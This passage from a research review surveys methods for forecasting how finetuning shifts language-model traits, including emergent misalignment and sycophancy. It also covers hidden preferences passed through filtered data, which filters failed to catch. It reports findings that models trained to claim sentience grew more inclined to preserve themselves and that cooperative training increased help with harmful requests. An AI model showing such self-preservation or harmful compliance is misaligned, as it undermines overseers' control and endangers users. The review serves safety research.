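The line fits the pooled results very well, but for models left out of the fit, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. R² compares the errors with how much the true rates vary, so sycophancy probably scored higher because its rates varied more. In seven of 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the left-out model's own average, which a real forecaster wouldn't know.

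Most training settings move a model along the line. A lower learning rate, for example, weakens the trait in both subjects. Changing which layers are trained can alter the line. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to home repair, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and training only the last three gave 0.37. Among models that had learned the unsafe trait equally well, at rates of at least 50%, training the last layers instead of the first lowered the rate in other subjects by a median of 28 points. Sycophancy spread about equally far either way. Corpus counts could not have predicted the difference for unsafe advice, because the models had the same pretraining.

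A forecast from this line also applies to only one way of judging answers. The main test classed 25.4% of a large set of answers as unsafe, while a stricter test from earlier research on emergent misalignment classed 4.3% of the same answers as misaligned.

The method needs the finetuned model's rate in the training subject and results from earlier models tested in both subjects. It could save a developer from testing every subject, but it can't help choose a dataset before training. It also tracks only one trait, so it can't predict whether a model that gives unsafe advice will seek power.

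### Adding the average of the data

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, make forecasts without training the model at all:

1. They run the original model on the training examples and record its activations at the last token of each.
2. They average these activations over the examples, separately for each layer.
3. While the model answers test questions, they multiply the averages by a number α and add them to its activations.
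4. The share of answers that show the behaviour is the forecast.

This method is like steering with a trait direction, but it doesn't require naming a trait first. It took roughly a fifth as much computing time as finetuning for Qwen3-14B and about a tenth as much for Gemma 3 12B.

The main tests used data with a hidden preference. For example, a model told to love pandas continued lists of numbers. The researchers removed any data that seemed related to the preference, then asked models for their favourite animal, leader or place. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B gave the preferred answer.

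| Preference | Before finetuning | Forecast | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything in these datasets, even when GPT-4o's prompt explained that data can carry hidden preferences. The forecasts for pandas and the UK therefore improved on both methods.

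The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but was 76 percentage points too low, possibly because an average doesn't reflect how many examples the model will train on. With α set to 2, the forecast was 17.6% whether the researchers averaged four examples or 256, while the actual finetuning used 8,747. A larger α made the model write nonsense.

For New York, the forecast was wrong even about the direction of the change. The preference also fell sharply, to 0.8%, after finetuning on neutral data, so the hidden preference can't explain most of the change. A forecaster has to predict the effect of finetuning in general as well as the effect of what is special about the data.

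The choice of α makes the accuracy hard to judge. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. They say they looked for the value that brought out the behaviour most while keeping the model coherent, which favours predictions of an increase. They also counted small predicted changes as failed predictions, using a threshold that varied by model and task. A forecaster would have to choose both α and the threshold before seeing the results.

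In the safety tests, the original Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of attack prompts. After finetuning on harmless instructions, the rate rose to 41.85% for a set that included safety topics and 44.85% for a set that didn't. The forecasts were 47.25% and 52.10%, so predicting no change would have been more accurate for both sets. The method beat that baseline on two sets of code.

### Projecting the data onto a trait

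Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 that starts from a chosen trait and needs the original model, the training data and a direction for that trait, which they call a persona vector. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) follows their procedure for finding persona vectors, using 2,400 answers per trait written under opposite instructions.

*Concept Influence* gives the formula for scoring a training example:

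score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the trait direction, x is the prompt, y is the training answer and y′ is the answer the model would have written itself. The function a gives the model's activations for a prompt and answer. If the training answer measures 3 along the direction for evil and the model's own answer measures 1, the example scores 2. The score subtracts the model's own answer because a model learns little from an answer it would have given anyway. A dataset's average score can rank it against other datasets, but converting that score into a rate of behaviour requires results from earlier finetuning.

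*Concept Influence* tests how well the method finds harmful examples in datasets where half the examples are harmless. The researchers removed the highest-scoring examples and trained the model again. This worked well for bad medical advice and offensive opinions. It was less reliable for mathematics with deliberate mistakes, which is not closely related to the evil trait they were measuring. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions.

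Finding bad examples is easier than predicting how much harm a dataset will do. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 facts, using two datasets for each fact. A model wrote the answers in both datasets. For one, it was told to assert the false fact. For the other, it was given a coherent description of a world where the fact was true. The researchers removed the instruction or description before training.

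The first kind of dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two kinds had similar projections on all eight traits tested. Both scored higher than matching true data on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. The method therefore detected that the data was false, but not which kind would cause more misalignment. It also covers only the traits someone chooses to test. Ordinary content filters did no better, flagging at most 2.2% of any false dataset. The researchers note that earlier studies also found that such filters miss data that looks harmless but causes harmful behaviour.

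A simpler measurement from Villegas-Suarez and colleagues was more successful. They wrote answers at five levels of wrongness in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, and measured how strongly the original model preferred the correct answers. The stronger this preference, the more misaligned the model became after training on the wrong answers. The correlation was above 0.8 in every subject, although five levels per subject is a small sample. In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60%. This forecast needs only the original model and the data, but it can't explain the difference between the two datasets about the same fact, because the original model's belief in that fact is the same for both. The belief remaining after training helped explain the difference, but measuring it requires the trained model.

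### Having a language model read the data

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, ask whether finetuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given failure, such as sycophancy or deception, by more than harmless finetuning would. Their benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. The best forecaster combines four numbers:

- how often this failure increased in earlier finetuning runs
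- how coherently the dataset pushes towards this failure, as rated by a language model that reads a report on the data
- the dataset's highest such rating for any failure
- how often the target model already shows the failure

The researchers fitted the weights on 12 weaker models, then tested the forecaster on 426 cases with five stronger models and new datasets. In pairs where the failure increased in only one case, the forecaster gave that case the higher probability about 80% of the time. Leading language models asked directly for a forecast did so 48% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

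The probabilities were also fairly accurate. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.134. The failure increased in 22% of the cases, so always forecasting 22% would have scored 0.173. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers in its prompt, ranked cases almost as well but scored 0.206, worse than that constant forecast.

The fitted weights suggest that the forecaster mostly predicts from how corrupting the dataset is overall and how common each failure is, and makes little use of links between particular traits. The largest weight by far is on the dataset's highest rating for any failure. When that rating is included, the rating for the specific failure gets a small negative weight.

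The researchers measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to clean training data, misalignment on those questions usually fell, but the benefit in open conversations was unclear. Each dataset tested had only 1,000 examples.

### A test for forecasts from the corpus

To test whether a pretraining corpus can predict which traits will change together, researchers could use Olmo 3 and its published training data, along with the tests of 24 traits that Hunter and colleagues have released. The procedure would be:

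1. Sample speakers from the corpus, such as forum users and fictional characters, and have a language model score each one for all 24 traits. The sample should include human characters, since an assistant can pick up habits from people in stories.
2. Calculate the PMI of each pair of traits across speakers.
3. For each trait to be trained, rank the other 23 by their PMI with it. The forecast is that traits near the top will rise most.
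4. Publish the rankings, the finetuning data, the tests and the rules for excluding failed runs.
5. Finetune Olmo 3 on each trait and on neutral data, with several random seeds, and subtract the neutral changes from the others.
6. Compare the predicted and actual rankings.

The sample has to be large because many traits are rare. If 2% of speakers are spiteful and 2% seek power, about 40 speakers in 100,000 would have both traits by chance. Finding 80 would be strong evidence of a link. In a sample of 1,000 speakers, the expected number is only 0.4, so a count would provide almost no evidence either way.

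The finetuning examples also need checking. Hunter and colleagues point out that natural answers rarely show only one trait. If the examples of spite are also dishonest, we could learn nothing about the corpus from an increase in dishonesty. They reduced this problem by scoring every example for every trait and replacing those that showed too much of an unintended trait.

The score would be Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of traits and d is the difference between a trait's predicted and actual rank. Suppose a forecast ranks five traits correctly except that it swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth. Then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. One in 15 random rankings would score at least as high, so the test needs many traits and several finetuning runs.

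The first baseline predicts **no change** in any trait. It gives every trait the same rank, so its rank correlation is undefined and has to count as 0. A second score based on the size of the errors would be a fairer comparison, since small changes are often the right forecast. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that neutral finetuning, on data with no intended preference, also shifted models' preferences for particular animals. Preferences that were more likely at the start fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. The changes under neutral finetuning should therefore serve as a stronger version of this baseline. In the study by Hunter and colleagues, these changes predicted the effects of training specific traits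 with a rank correlation of 0.34.

**General good or bad**, the second baseline, predicts that training any bad trait will raise all the bad traits and lower the good ones, and that training a good trait will do the reverse. The weights in *Alignment Forecasting* suggest that this baseline will be hard to beat. Corpus counts would be worth the effort only if they predicted which bad traits rise most, or predicted exceptions to the rule.

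Hunter and colleagues found that training models to claim sentience made them more inclined to preserve themselves, the largest such effect of any apparently harmless trait. Fictional machines that claim to be conscious often resist being switched off, so counting how often the two traits appear in the same character might have predicted this. They also found that training models to be cooperative made them more willing to help with harmful requests, and it is harder to see how a count would have predicted that.

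**Another model's guess** is the third baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 read the definitions and questions for the 24 traits and predicted the changes without seeing any results. Its best forecasts had a correlation of about 0.35 with the measured changes, and telling it to reason from persona theory gave no clear advantage over letting it use its own judgement. When the original models predicted how finetuning would change them, the correlation was 0.24. A language model's guess may already draw on associations from pretraining text, so forecasts from co-occurrence counts would add little if they were only as accurate.

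These figures come from other models and from changes measured without subtracting the neutral part, so every baseline would have to be measured again on Olmo 3. It would also make sense to include a stronger baseline that needs no training or corpus. Hunter and colleagues instructed a model to show one trait, measured the others, and found that the results predicted the effects of finetuning with a correlation of 0.58.

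The test should cover both the base model and the finished assistant. In Qwen3.5-9B's base model, the effects of putting eight examples in the prompt predicted the effects of finetuning, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlation was only 0.16 in the post-trained version. If the corpus ranking works on Olmo's base model but fails on its assistant, post-training is the likely reason. If it fails on both, either the counts missed the relevant text or the idea is wrong.

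Much of this work already exists in separate studies:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Public corpus with models from every training stage | Available for Olmo 3 |
| Comparing corpus counts with behaviour | Done for stereotypes, facts and verb tenses |
| Scoring speakers in a corpus for many dispositions | Not done |
| Training one trait and measuring the others | Done for 24 traits in Qwen and Nemotron models |
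| Scoring forecasts made without seeing the results | Done for language models' guesses |
| Registering a ranking from corpus counts and testing it | Not done |

The closest work on how traits form in Olmo 3, by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, leaves explanations based on the training data to future research. The missing steps don't require pretraining a new model. The main new cost would be having a language model read and score a large sample of speakers.
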